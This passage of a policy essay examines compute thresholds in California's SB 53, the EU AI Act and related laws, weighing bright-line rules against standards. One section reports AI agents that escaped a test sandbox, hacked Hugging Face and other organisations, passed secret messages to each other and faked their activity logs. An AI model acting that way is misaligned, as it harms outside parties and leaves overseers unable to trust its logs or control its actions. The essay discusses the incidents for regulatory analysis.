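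The Fed published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* that April. The review, led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first. It also faulted the Fed's supervisors for failing to appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming and for not making it fix the problems they did find. It concluded that the looser rules after 2018 and pressure for less assertive supervision had made supervisors less effective.

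Under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have had to meet the full liquidity requirement. The review estimated that it would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023. This is good evidence that the change removed a warning, but weaker evidence that the old line would have saved the bank, because supervisors already had other warnings and acted on them too slowly. Total assets were also an imperfect proxy for risk, since a bank of the same size with insured deposits and short-term bonds would have been much safer.

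Delays made matters worse. The Fed measured a bank's size as an average over four quarters and then gave the bank time to adjust. Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion around the end of 2020, but its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024. Such delays are reasonable for a bank that grows by 5 percent a year. France has gone further. Since 2020, it has applied many of its size-based duties only to firms that have been above the line for five years in a row, which should reduce crowding just below it.

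A five-year delay would be far too long for an AI company. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so its delay is much shorter, but it can still matter. A frontier developer whose revenue grew from $400 million one year to $4 billion the next would have no duty to publish a safety framework until the January after the second year.

### Who may change the number

The simplest way to keep a line up to date is to adjust it by formula. Companies planning a merger in the United States have to notify the antitrust agencies if the deal is large enough. The basic threshold stayed at $15 million from the 1970s until 2000, when Congress raised it to $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments, starting in 2005, for changes in gross national product. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. Nobody has to lobby for each adjustment or defend it in court, and a company planning a merger can't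 influence gross national product.

Lawmakers have no comparable index for compute. Suppose a statute lowered a threshold of 10^26 operations in step with the compute needed for a given ability. After three years, the threshold would be about 6 × 10^24, below Europe's, if that compute halved every nine months, and 2.1 × 10^25, above Europe's, if it halved every sixteen. Both rates come from serious estimates. California's vetoed SB 1047, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have raised its dollar amounts automatically with inflation but had a state agency set later compute figures by regulation.

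An agency can't change a statutory number without the legal power to do so, even when the number has become unworkable. The Clean Air Act requires permits for facilities that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of an air pollutant a year, depending on the program and the type of facility. Those figures suit pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, but even a large apartment building or a school can emit that much carbon dioxide. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to regulate greenhouse gases, it calculated that one permit program would grow from fewer than 15,000 facilities to about 6.1 million. It therefore announced a threshold of 100,000 tons a year for these gases.

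In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the EPA could not change the tonnage thresholds written into the statute. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency may not "tailor" legislation by rewriting unambiguous statutory terms, and few terms are less ambiguous than a number of tons. The Court also held that greenhouse gases alone did not trigger the permit requirement. The EPA could still make facilities control these gases if they already needed a permit for other pollutants, and those facilities produced most of the emissions it had wanted to cover.

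The case is a warning to anyone drafting a federal compute threshold. If Congress wrote 10^26 operations into a statute and said nothing about revision, the Commerce Department would have to apply that figure even if a phone app eventually exceeded it. A clear number is easy to follow, but for the same reason an agency has no room to interpret it sensibly.

The EU AI Act gives its regulator, the European Commission, much more power. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, accounting for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a *delegated act*, which changes certain details of a law without a full legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Either can also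 revoke the Commission's power to do this. The Commission can therefore change the threshold within months, but the law sets no deadline for deciding whether a change is necessary.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature, which can ignore them.

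An earlier, stronger version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2025, let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), records that by September legislators had replaced this power with the annual advice to address opponents' concerns. A company that opposes regulation has an obvious reason to prefer advice, but legislators may also reasonably want to decide for themselves who has to obey a law, especially if the attorney general who enforces it could otherwise extend it.

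The instructions for the annual review, in the text that AGORA reproduces, tend to favor bright lines. They require the department to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria and less well on the third. A capability threshold would do poorly on the first, because nobody can test a model before training it.

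The department also has to make sure that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development. This could require a higher number as training runs grow, which is what Sacks would want. But if some of Anthropic's Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, as McCandlish said in December, it could require a lower number or a different measure.

Even a good review can have no effect. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends regular reviews, but notes that American agencies often treat them as box-checking. The bank threshold suggests that revision carries a further risk, because the people with the most to gain from it are usually those it would release from a duty.

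### What SB 53 required after the Hugging Face hack

The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 tested SB 53 in its first year. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper that two California Assembly committees prepared for a joint hearing on 10 August, describes about 17,600 hacking actions by OpenAI's models between 9 and 13 July. At the hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

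Snow could have meant the 10^26 compute threshold, which McCandlish later blamed, or the level of harm that makes an incident reportable. Both matter, because a developer only has to report an incident if it involved a frontier model and was a "critical safety incident". The statute recognizes four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
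- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but no one has reported a death or injury. The hack was also an unsupervised cyberattack, one of the events included in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the hack caused harm on that scale.

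The case for a report therefore rests on deception. Mission Local reported that an investigation by METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers only tests designed to produce deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

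OpenAI could still argue that the faked logs did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. "Materially increased" is a standard, and reasonable people could disagree about how it applies to models that broke into another company without being told to. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the logs. The background paper for the hearing also left deception out of its summary of what developers must report, though it mentioned death, injury and $1 billion in damage. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which doesn't address the deception category either.

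It is harder to say whether the models were above the compute threshold, because outsiders have no confirmed training totals for them. KQED identified one as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was probably a frontier developer in any case, since Epoch AI estimates that its older GPT-4.5 was trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the duty to report depends on the models involved in the incident.

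At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, called it "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. If she meant compute, her remark conflicts with the estimate for GPT-4.5, which had been released by then. She also thought it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The compute question turns out not to matter much for this incident:

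| | Current definition of an incident, as the state applied it | A definition that includes break-ins without injury |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model above 10^26 | No report required | Report required |
| Both models below 10^26 | No report required | No report required |

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would move a model from the bottom row to the top, but this makes no difference under the current definition of an incident, so that definition was enough to keep the hack outside the law. The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle, but it would have mattered only if California had widened the definition. If McCandlish blamed compute alone, his explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete.

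State Sen. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. The bill also had a compute threshold of 10^26, along with a minimum training cost, so he must think that at least one of the models was above the threshold. It differed in the kind of incident that had to be reported. It would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if nobody had been hurt.

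SB 53 might also have had a broader definition. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists, among the late concessions to opponents, a change limiting certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Bodily injury was thus the bright line that decided the Hugging Face case. That line is easy to check and hard to call arbitrary, but it failed in the law's first year because that year's most important event was a near miss.

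### Reporting rules elsewhere

The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect at the start of 2027, would not have done better. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that both use essentially California's definition and that no breakout so far has clearly met it. Meanwhile, companies have decided for themselves when to disclose incidents. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a public inbox. Google waited almost two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

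Europe has had a similar argument about definitions, despite its lower compute threshold. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack, because the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by results such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. The Commission has advised that cybersecurity breaches count, but its advice is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) consider the hack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

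California eventually acted against OpenAI under much older law. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. Neither claim depends on compute or bodily injury. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that company officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has.

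Here a broad standard reached conduct that a detailed statute had missed, which is roughly what Dickinson would want the general law to do. But Bonta sued four months after the hack, and he alleges that OpenAI still refused to give him details of all the incidents it knew about. A duty to report within 15 days would have given the state some of that information in the summer.

### How California may redraw its lines

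In August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That description closely matches the Hugging Face hack, but it may be too narrow, because it might not cover a model that disabled a company's systems without exposing anything confidential.

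GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, goes further, recommending that companies report near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use, and that serious ones be independently investigated. It also recommends that lawmakers test safe harbors, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some of the consequences. That would address a disincentive to report, since a company that discloses a near miss today may be giving the attorney general evidence against itself.

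Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that wider duties could protect OpenAI from competitors and would push costs onto independent developers and startups. He also thought the safeguards might be necessary. The 10^26 threshold matters more here than it did in the hack, because as long as it stays, most startups would have none of the new duties, however broadly California defined an incident. If the state lowered or removed it, Kimura's objection would be much stronger.

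The state may be considering just that. In November the Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Newsom had ordered. The accompanying release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists a recommendation to expand the reporting of safety incidents, which would address the gap that the hack exposed. The report also recommends independent testing during training, development and deployment, state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and baseline standards for "all AI companies", set by the state instead of by the companies. If "all" is meant literally, a compute threshold would play no part in deciding who has to meet those standards.

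The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but every update requires a new vote.

The narrow definition of an incident also makes the compute threshold harder to correct. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Department of Technology must base its advice on recent evidence. The department could learn from reports of near misses how much compute the models involved had used, and whether many were below 10^26. If developers only have to report incidents that hurt somebody or meet the vague test for deception, the department may have almost no evidence until after the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent.

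## When ease of use and predictability justify misclassification

Legislators could avoid a lot of misclassification by having experts study every AI model, but at some point the studies would cost more than the errors they prevent. Most laws therefore allow some errors. Lawyers and economists have tried since the 1970s to work out how many a legislature should accept.

### Three ways to retire a pilot

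The law professor Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), imagined an official who has to decide when airline pilots must stop flying. The official wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver compares three ways to write this down:

- A birthday rule: nobody may fly a commercial airplane after turning 60. (The Federal Aviation Administration adopted this rule in 1959, and Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007.)
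- A risk standard: nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- A set of tables: nobody may fly who has one of the listed combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

Diver calls a law *transparent* if its words mean the same thing to everyone, *accessible* if people can apply it without much effort, and *congruent* if it produces the results the lawmaker wanted. The birthday rule is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many safe pilots. The risk standard is short and seems to match the official's purpose, but two doctors could disagree about the same pilot. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but somebody has to take every measurement and look it up.

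Exceptions don't solve the problem. If the official exempts older pilots who are "reasonably healthy", the rule becomes vague again. If he exempts those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, the rule is clear but tests the wrong thing. Diver also doubts that the age limit is as easy to administer as it looks, because its defenders will have to spend time answering requests for exceptions.

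In AI law, a threshold of 10^26 operations corresponds to the birthday rule, a duty of reasonable care corresponds to the risk standard, and a long list of capability tests with a cutoff for each would correspond to the tables. A law based on such a list could be both precise and accurate if people were willing to pay for the testing.

### What each kind of law costs

The economist Isaac Ehrlich and the legal scholar Richard Posner made an early attempt to analyze the costs and benefits of precision in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). Diver drew loosely on their work when he sorted the effects of precision into how well people comply, how many cases the law misclassifies, the cost of writing the law, and the cost of applying it. He expected large legislatures to favor vague wording, because their members can agree on "unreasonable risk" without agreeing on a number.

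Louis Kaplow of Harvard gave the best-known version of this analysis in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He argues that rules and standards differ only in when somebody works out what the law requires. His encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) uses water pollution as an example. A legislature can list the substances that nobody may release, or it can ban the release of "hazardous substances" and let courts decide after a release whether the substance was hazardous.

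The list takes more work to write, because the legislature has to research every substance, including some that nobody will ever spill. But the general ban is harder to learn, because a company has to predict what a court will decide. It is also harder to enforce, because each court has to hear evidence about whether a substance is dangerous, which the list would have settled.

The legislature pays for writing once, while the other costs recur, so a lot depends on how often the question comes up:

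a rule is cheaper if: extra cost of writing it < number of times the question arises × extra cost of answering it under a standard

Suppose it costs $2 million to study a chemical, and arguing about its danger in court costs $50,000 more per case than looking it up on a list. The rule pays for itself after 40 cases. If factories release the chemical every week, the legislature should put it on the list, but if they release it once in a generation, a court can decide whether it is dangerous.

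The form of a law also affects what people do. A company that can look up a chemical usually will, and can then avoid releasing a dangerous one. A company that would have to pay for a legal opinion may guess instead, and either release something harmful or spend heavily to contain something harmless. A rule can therefore prevent more harm than a standard, even if a court applying the standard would have classified the chemical more accurately, because the court decides only after the chemical has been released.

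### Where over-inclusion comes from

Kaplow thinks the over-inclusion often attributed to rules comes mostly from making them simple. A tax code consists of rules, yet it distinguishes far more situations than a jury would if asked how much a taxpayer ought to pay. A standard lets a court consider everything, but courts rarely do. In a small negligence case, nobody commissions extensive expert studies, and the judge relies on a few obvious facts.

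A compute threshold misclassifies models because it relies on only one fact about them. A legislature could write a rule that uses more facts. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, set a separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences. A rule could also set a lower threshold for models that anyone can download, and exempt models that only transcribe speech. Conversely, an official who had complete discretion but considered only a model's size would misclassify about the same models as a compute threshold does.

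Schauer's argument that a rule must sometimes give the wrong answer still holds, since drafters can't foresee every case, however detailed they make the rule. But they can make wrong answers less frequent by putting more work into the detail.

The extra detail may also burden people less than expected, because they skip the parts that don't concern them. Kaplow's example is a complicated set of permitted routes for trucks carrying hazardous materials. Most drivers ignore it, while companies that regularly haul such materials learn it. A startup that makes speech-recognition software could likewise ignore ten pages about models trained on DNA. A long AI statute need not be hard on small firms, as long as they can tell from the first page whether they need to read the rest.

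### Few training runs, thousands of developers

Kaplow's reasoning can support either side of the AI debate. Very few companies train frontier models, and CSIS counted only about eighteen models above 10^25 operations in May 2026, so it would make little sense to spend years perfecting a rule for them. If a regulator spends $1 million assessing a model that cost $100 million to train, the assessment adds 1 percent to the cost.

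Rapid change also favors a standard, as the law professor Russell Korobkin points out in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000). As a safety device gets cheaper, leaving it out of a product may be reasonable one year and careless the next. A standard of reasonable care gives the right answer in both years, but lawmakers would have to rewrite a rule to keep up. Suppose it costs $5 million to research a good compute threshold, and 1,000 developers rely on it. The research costs $500 per developer per year if the threshold lasts ten years, but $5,000 if it is out of date after one.

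However, many more developers need to know that the law does not cover them. For thousands of startups, universities and hobbyists, the only legal question is whether the duties apply to them, and they face it each time they plan a new model. They need the answer before training, when they can still change the plan or set money aside. If a court ruled in 2029 that a university's 2027 model had been dangerous enough to be covered, the ruling would come too late for the university to do either.

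A legislature can use a number to tell thousands of developers whether the law applies to them, and a standard to tell the few it covers how careful they have to be. California and the EU more or less do this. Kaplow notes that laws that rely on self-reporting tend to work well when the people reporting can learn the relevant facts much more easily than the government can. Developers can do so with compute.

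A licensing law can leave even more to judgment. Diver noticed that legislators usually state licensing criteria more vaguely than prohibitions. He thought this made sense because a licensing official has relatively few cases and has to predict how something complicated will turn out. An applicant also gets an answer before acting, so vague criteria can delay a developer but won't get it punished for misreading them. Under a bill like MONITOR, officials could decide each application by a standard, but developers would still need a numerical threshold to know whether they have to apply.

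### How a few large firms can shape a standard

Kaplow's analysis assumes that regulators can find out what a precaution costs. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, ask what happens if only the firms know. Their example is a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold as a cushion against losses. More capital makes the banking system safer, but it is worth requiring only if it costs the banks little.

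A regulator that uses a rule has to guess how much it costs banks to raise capital, but one that requires only "due care" can watch what banks do before it decides what due care means. When many banks raise a lot of capital in anticipation, the cost is probably low, and the regulator can require the same of the rest. Banks that raised too little then have to catch up, which costs more than raising enough at the start.

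This works well with many small banks, because no single bank can change the overall outcome. A large bank that dominates the market knows that the regulator is watching, so it has a reason to raise little capital even if more would be cheap. If catching up is expensive enough, the regulator will decide that it is no longer worth forcing the bank to do so, and the bank gets the lenient requirement it wanted. A rule announced in advance prevents this, although the model assumes that the regulator always enforces its rules.

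Frontier AI looks more like the market with one big bank. A few companies train the largest models, and adding a safeguard to a finished model can be much more expensive than designing it in. If a law required "adequate" monitoring and the three largest developers all installed something weak, a regulator might take this as evidence that better monitoring was impractical. Having so few frontier developers makes a standard cheap to apply, but it also gives each developer more influence over what the standard comes to mean. Korobkin observes that companies can easily comply with a standard of normal industry practice because they already know what their competitors do. In an industry of five companies, such a standard would in effect let those companies set their own legal requirements.

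This does not always make a rule the better choice. Kotowski and colleagues show that a regulator very unsure about costs can learn a lot by watching before it sets rules, even if some of what it sees is posturing. AI regulators are very unsure, so it may be best for them to fix in advance the few requirements they are confident about and leave the others open.

### A worked example with invented numbers

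Suppose a state has 1,000 AI developers, 12 of which are building dangerous models. Every figure in this example is made up. The state is considering three laws:

- **Number.** Each developer spends $1,000 to check its compute against a threshold. The law covers 15 developers, 9 of them dangerous.
- **Standard.** Evaluators assess every developer's model, at $200,000 each. They make mistakes too, but fewer. The law covers 13 developers, 11 of them dangerous.
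- **Filter.** Each developer checks its compute against a lower threshold, and evaluators assess only the 60 developers above it. They end up covering the same 13 as under the standard.

Under all three laws, each covered developer spends $2 million on its duties.

| | Number | Standard | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking compute | $1 million | None | $1 million |
| Assessments | None | $200 million | $12 million |
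| Duties of covered developers | $30 million | $26 million | $26 million |
| Total | $31 million | $226 million | $39 million |
| Harmless developers covered | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous developers missed | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The standard catches two more dangerous developers than the number does and costs $195 million more, so it is worth the money only if missing a dangerous developer costs society more than $97.5 million on average. The filter catches the same two for $8 million more than the number, so it is worth having if a miss costs more than $4 million on average.

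The cost of a miss depends on how much good the law would have done. SB 53 addresses catastrophes such as $1 billion in property damage. If covering a dangerous developer reduces the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by one percentage point, missing that developer costs $10 million on average, a loss large enough to justify the filter but not the standard. Coverage would have to reduce the chance by almost ten percentage points to justify the standard, and a short transparency report is very unlikely to do that. But if the catastrophe were a pandemic causing $100 billion in damage, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point would justify either law.

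The next table shows how much a miss has to cost, under different assumptions, before the standard or the filter is a better choice than the number. The second row uses $500,000 as the price of a thorough evaluation, a figure from *Transformer*'s essay on compute thresholds.

| What changes | Standard | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $97.5 million | $4 million |
| An assessment costs $500,000 | $247.5 million | $13 million |
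| An assessment costs $20,000 | $7.5 million | Better even if misses cost nothing |
| The duties cost $50,000 per developer | $99.5 million | $6 million |
| The duties cost $100 million per developer | Better even if misses cost nothing | Better even if misses cost nothing |

The last row resembles a licensing law under which each covered developer loses months of sales. Under the numerical threshold, six harmless developers bear $100 million in costs each, and exempting four of them is enough to justify paying for assessments.

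The number of developers matters too. If the state had only 20 developers instead of 1,000, with the same 12 dangerous ones among them, the standard would cost $30 million and the numerical threshold would cost $30.02 million. The standard would be slightly cheaper and miss fewer dangerous developers, which is consistent with Kaplow's point about frequency.

The filter does well in this example because at least 11 of the 12 dangerous developers are above its lower threshold, so the evaluators can catch the same 11 as under the standard. If two of those 11 were below the threshold, the filter would catch nine, the same as the number, and would cost $4 million more. A legislature that relies on a filter therefore has to set the threshold low enough to include the dangerous developers, and keep lowering it if dangerous models take less compute every year.

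In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Eric Posner objects to all calculations of this kind by asking where the legislature would get the numbers. If it holds hearings thorough enough to show which conduct is harmful, it has learned enough to write a rule and doesn't need to consider a standard. If it relies on rough guesses, it has to decide whether guessing is good enough, which takes another calculation based on more guesses, and so on without end. He adds that real legislatures mostly imitate earlier laws. The spread of the 10^26 figure from Biden's order to the state laws fits this description.

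Posner accepts that people can still use a model to identify which quantities to think about. In the example, if the filter finds the same developers as the standard, it does so for $187 million less, whatever a miss costs. The choice between the filter and the number alone is harder, because it depends on how many dangerous models fall below a given amount of compute, which nobody has measured.

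### Montana's reasonable speeds

Montana once used a standard where most places use a number. After Congress abolished the national speed limit in late 1995, the state had no numerical daytime limit for cars on its highways. Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions", though people remember the wording as "reasonable and prudent". Drivers had to take into account the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's slope, width and surface, and the view ahead.

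On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph, then gave him a ticket. It was daylight, the road was dry and almost empty, and Stanko was driving a nearly new Camaro. But the road was narrow, with hills, curves and an occasional bump from frost. A jury convicted him, and he appealed.

During the argument in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), a Montana Supreme Court justice asked the state's attorney general how fast a person could drive a new car, on a clear day with light traffic, and be sure of obeying the law. He replied that it depended on the place and ultimately on an officer's discretion. Montana had about 190 officers on the road, and they had no guidelines on what speed was too fast.

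American courts can strike down a criminal law as *void for vagueness* if it does not tell ordinary people what it forbids, or if it lets the police enforce it however they like. The US Supreme Court considers arbitrary enforcement the more important concern. The Montana court held that the speed law failed on both counts. *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (Deseret News, 1998) reports that the vote was four to three. Justice Terry Trieweiler, who wrote the main opinion, objected that the law listed factors to consider without weighting them. In his dissent in *State v. Stanko*, Justice Regnier stated a test that a vague law can pass more easily, under which the law must be reasonably clear about the conduct in the case.

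The majority accepted some standards, leaving the laws against careless and reckless driving in place. Flathead Beacon's *The Legendary Montanabahn* (2015) reports that the court upheld two other tickets Stanko received for driving 117 and 121 mph on a two-lane highway. Reckless driving is also a vague offense, but almost any driver going 121 mph would know they were committing it without a numerical speed limit.

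Courts would probably treat an AI law more leniently. *Stanko* is binding only in Montana and concerned a criminal offense, while SB 53's penalties are civil. US courts tolerate more vagueness in civil regulation of businesses, partly because a company can ask a lawyer or the regulator what the law means. But under a pure standard, a startup that asked whether its next model would be "dangerous enough" could be told that it depends, as the attorney general answered in *Stanko*. Trieweiler's objection would also apply to the EU AI Act's seven unweighted criteria for designating smaller models.

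Montana's road deaths do not clearly show whether the standard was dangerous. In 1997, 265 people died, the most since the early 1980s, as Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reported. A state official told the paper that the law had been "like an invitation" to people who wanted to see how fast their cars could go. But Flathead Beacon describes deaths in those years as mostly in line with the historical trend, apart from 1997. The standard was also in force throughout 1996, when only about 200 people died, so it can't explain the jump to 265 by itself. Around 270 people died in 2002, after the state had gone back to numerical limits.

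Montana has too few traffic deaths for three years of data to show clearly whether the standard made driving more dangerous. If 215 deaths a year are normal, chance alone will often move the total by 15 and occasionally by 30. If the standard raised the average speed on every road from 65 mph to 67, deaths would rise by about 15 percent, or 32 a year, using Elvik's exponent for rural roads. That increase is hard to distinguish from chance. A proper study would compare Montana with similar states that kept numerical limits and adjust for miles driven. The episode is good evidence that a standard can leave people unsure what is legal, but it doesn't establish whether a standard makes them less safe.

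### How people respond to vague and precise laws

Korobkin suggested that psychological biases might affect rules and standards differently. One such bias is the self-serving bias, the tendency to believe what suits us. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students try to settle a lawsuit over a road accident. All the students read the same documents and predicted what a judge would award. When they learned before reading whether they would play the plaintiff or the defendant, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 percent failed to settle.

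A developer that has to decide whether its own model is reasonably safe has a stake in the answer from the start. Even if it is completely sincere, it may expect a more favorable ruling than a neutral reader would. Self-serving bias can also affect what a developer includes in a compute total, but there is less room for it there.

Hindsight bias affects whoever applies the standard. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, also in 1995, asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those asked before any flood, 24 percent thought the city should take the precaution, but 57 percent of those told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not having taken it. A jury judging a developer after a catastrophe could easily make the same mistake. This is a reason to have evaluators apply a standard before a model's release instead of leaving it to the courts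 afterwards, as Dickinson would.

In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (2009), Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman surveyed several hundred students in Israel and the United States about a hypothetical decision to break the law. Every student faced the same expected penalty, but some were unsure what the law meant, while others were unsure whether anyone would enforce it. The students were less willing to comply when the law's meaning was unclear. This counts against the argument that a vague law deters people who would do everything a clear law allowed, since the students seem to have treated the vagueness as permission.

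Constantine Boussalis, Feldman and Henry Smith (2018) gave people a document to edit, with either general or detailed instructions, some of which also mentioned monitoring or appealed to good faith. People with detailed instructions did the job better. But the editors had little to gain by avoiding the work, whereas a developer may save millions of dollars by reading its duties narrowly. None of these four studies tested companies with legal departments, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

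### When a wrong answer is acceptable

Diver thought that when a single error does great damage, lawmakers should make avoiding misclassification their main concern, even if the law has to be flexible or complicated. One of his examples is the death penalty, where the US Supreme Court has rejected rigid sentencing laws because of the harm of executing the wrong person. When an agency handles a huge number of small cases, the cost of deciding them matters more. Of four federal agencies Diver studied, the mine safety agency had the most cases and the clearest schedule of penalties.

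It is therefore acceptable for the law to cover many harmless models when the duty is light and developers can meet it quickly. Such over-inclusion is much harder to accept when a developer has to stop and wait, unless the developer has an easy way to show that its model is harmless.

Whether under-inclusion is acceptable depends on how much harm a model missed by the threshold could do and whether anyone could reverse it. If a company runs a model on its own servers and somebody discovers a dangerous ability after release, the company can restrict or withdraw the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies other people have made. The same compute threshold can therefore be acceptable for a model that stays on its developer's servers and too high for one that anyone can download. The kind of harm also matters. OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face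 for a hack, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

A miss is also less serious if another law would cover the same model. In Europe, the Commission's power to designate smaller models provides this backup, but a developer below California's threshold is subject mainly to general law.

Finally, it matters whether developers can choose to be misclassified. A dangerous pilot can't avoid Diver's birthday rule by getting younger, but a developer may get below a compute threshold by training more efficiently, and developers with more to hide have more reason to try. Suppose two of the nine dangerous developers that the number covers in the invented example do this. The number now misses five dangerous developers instead of three, while the filter still misses only one because its threshold is lower. The filter therefore catches four more dangerous developers than the number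 does, up from two, and is worth having if a miss costs more than $3 million, down from $4 million. A threshold's error rate can therefore rise from acceptable to unacceptable after the law is passed, even if neither the number nor the danger of the models changes.
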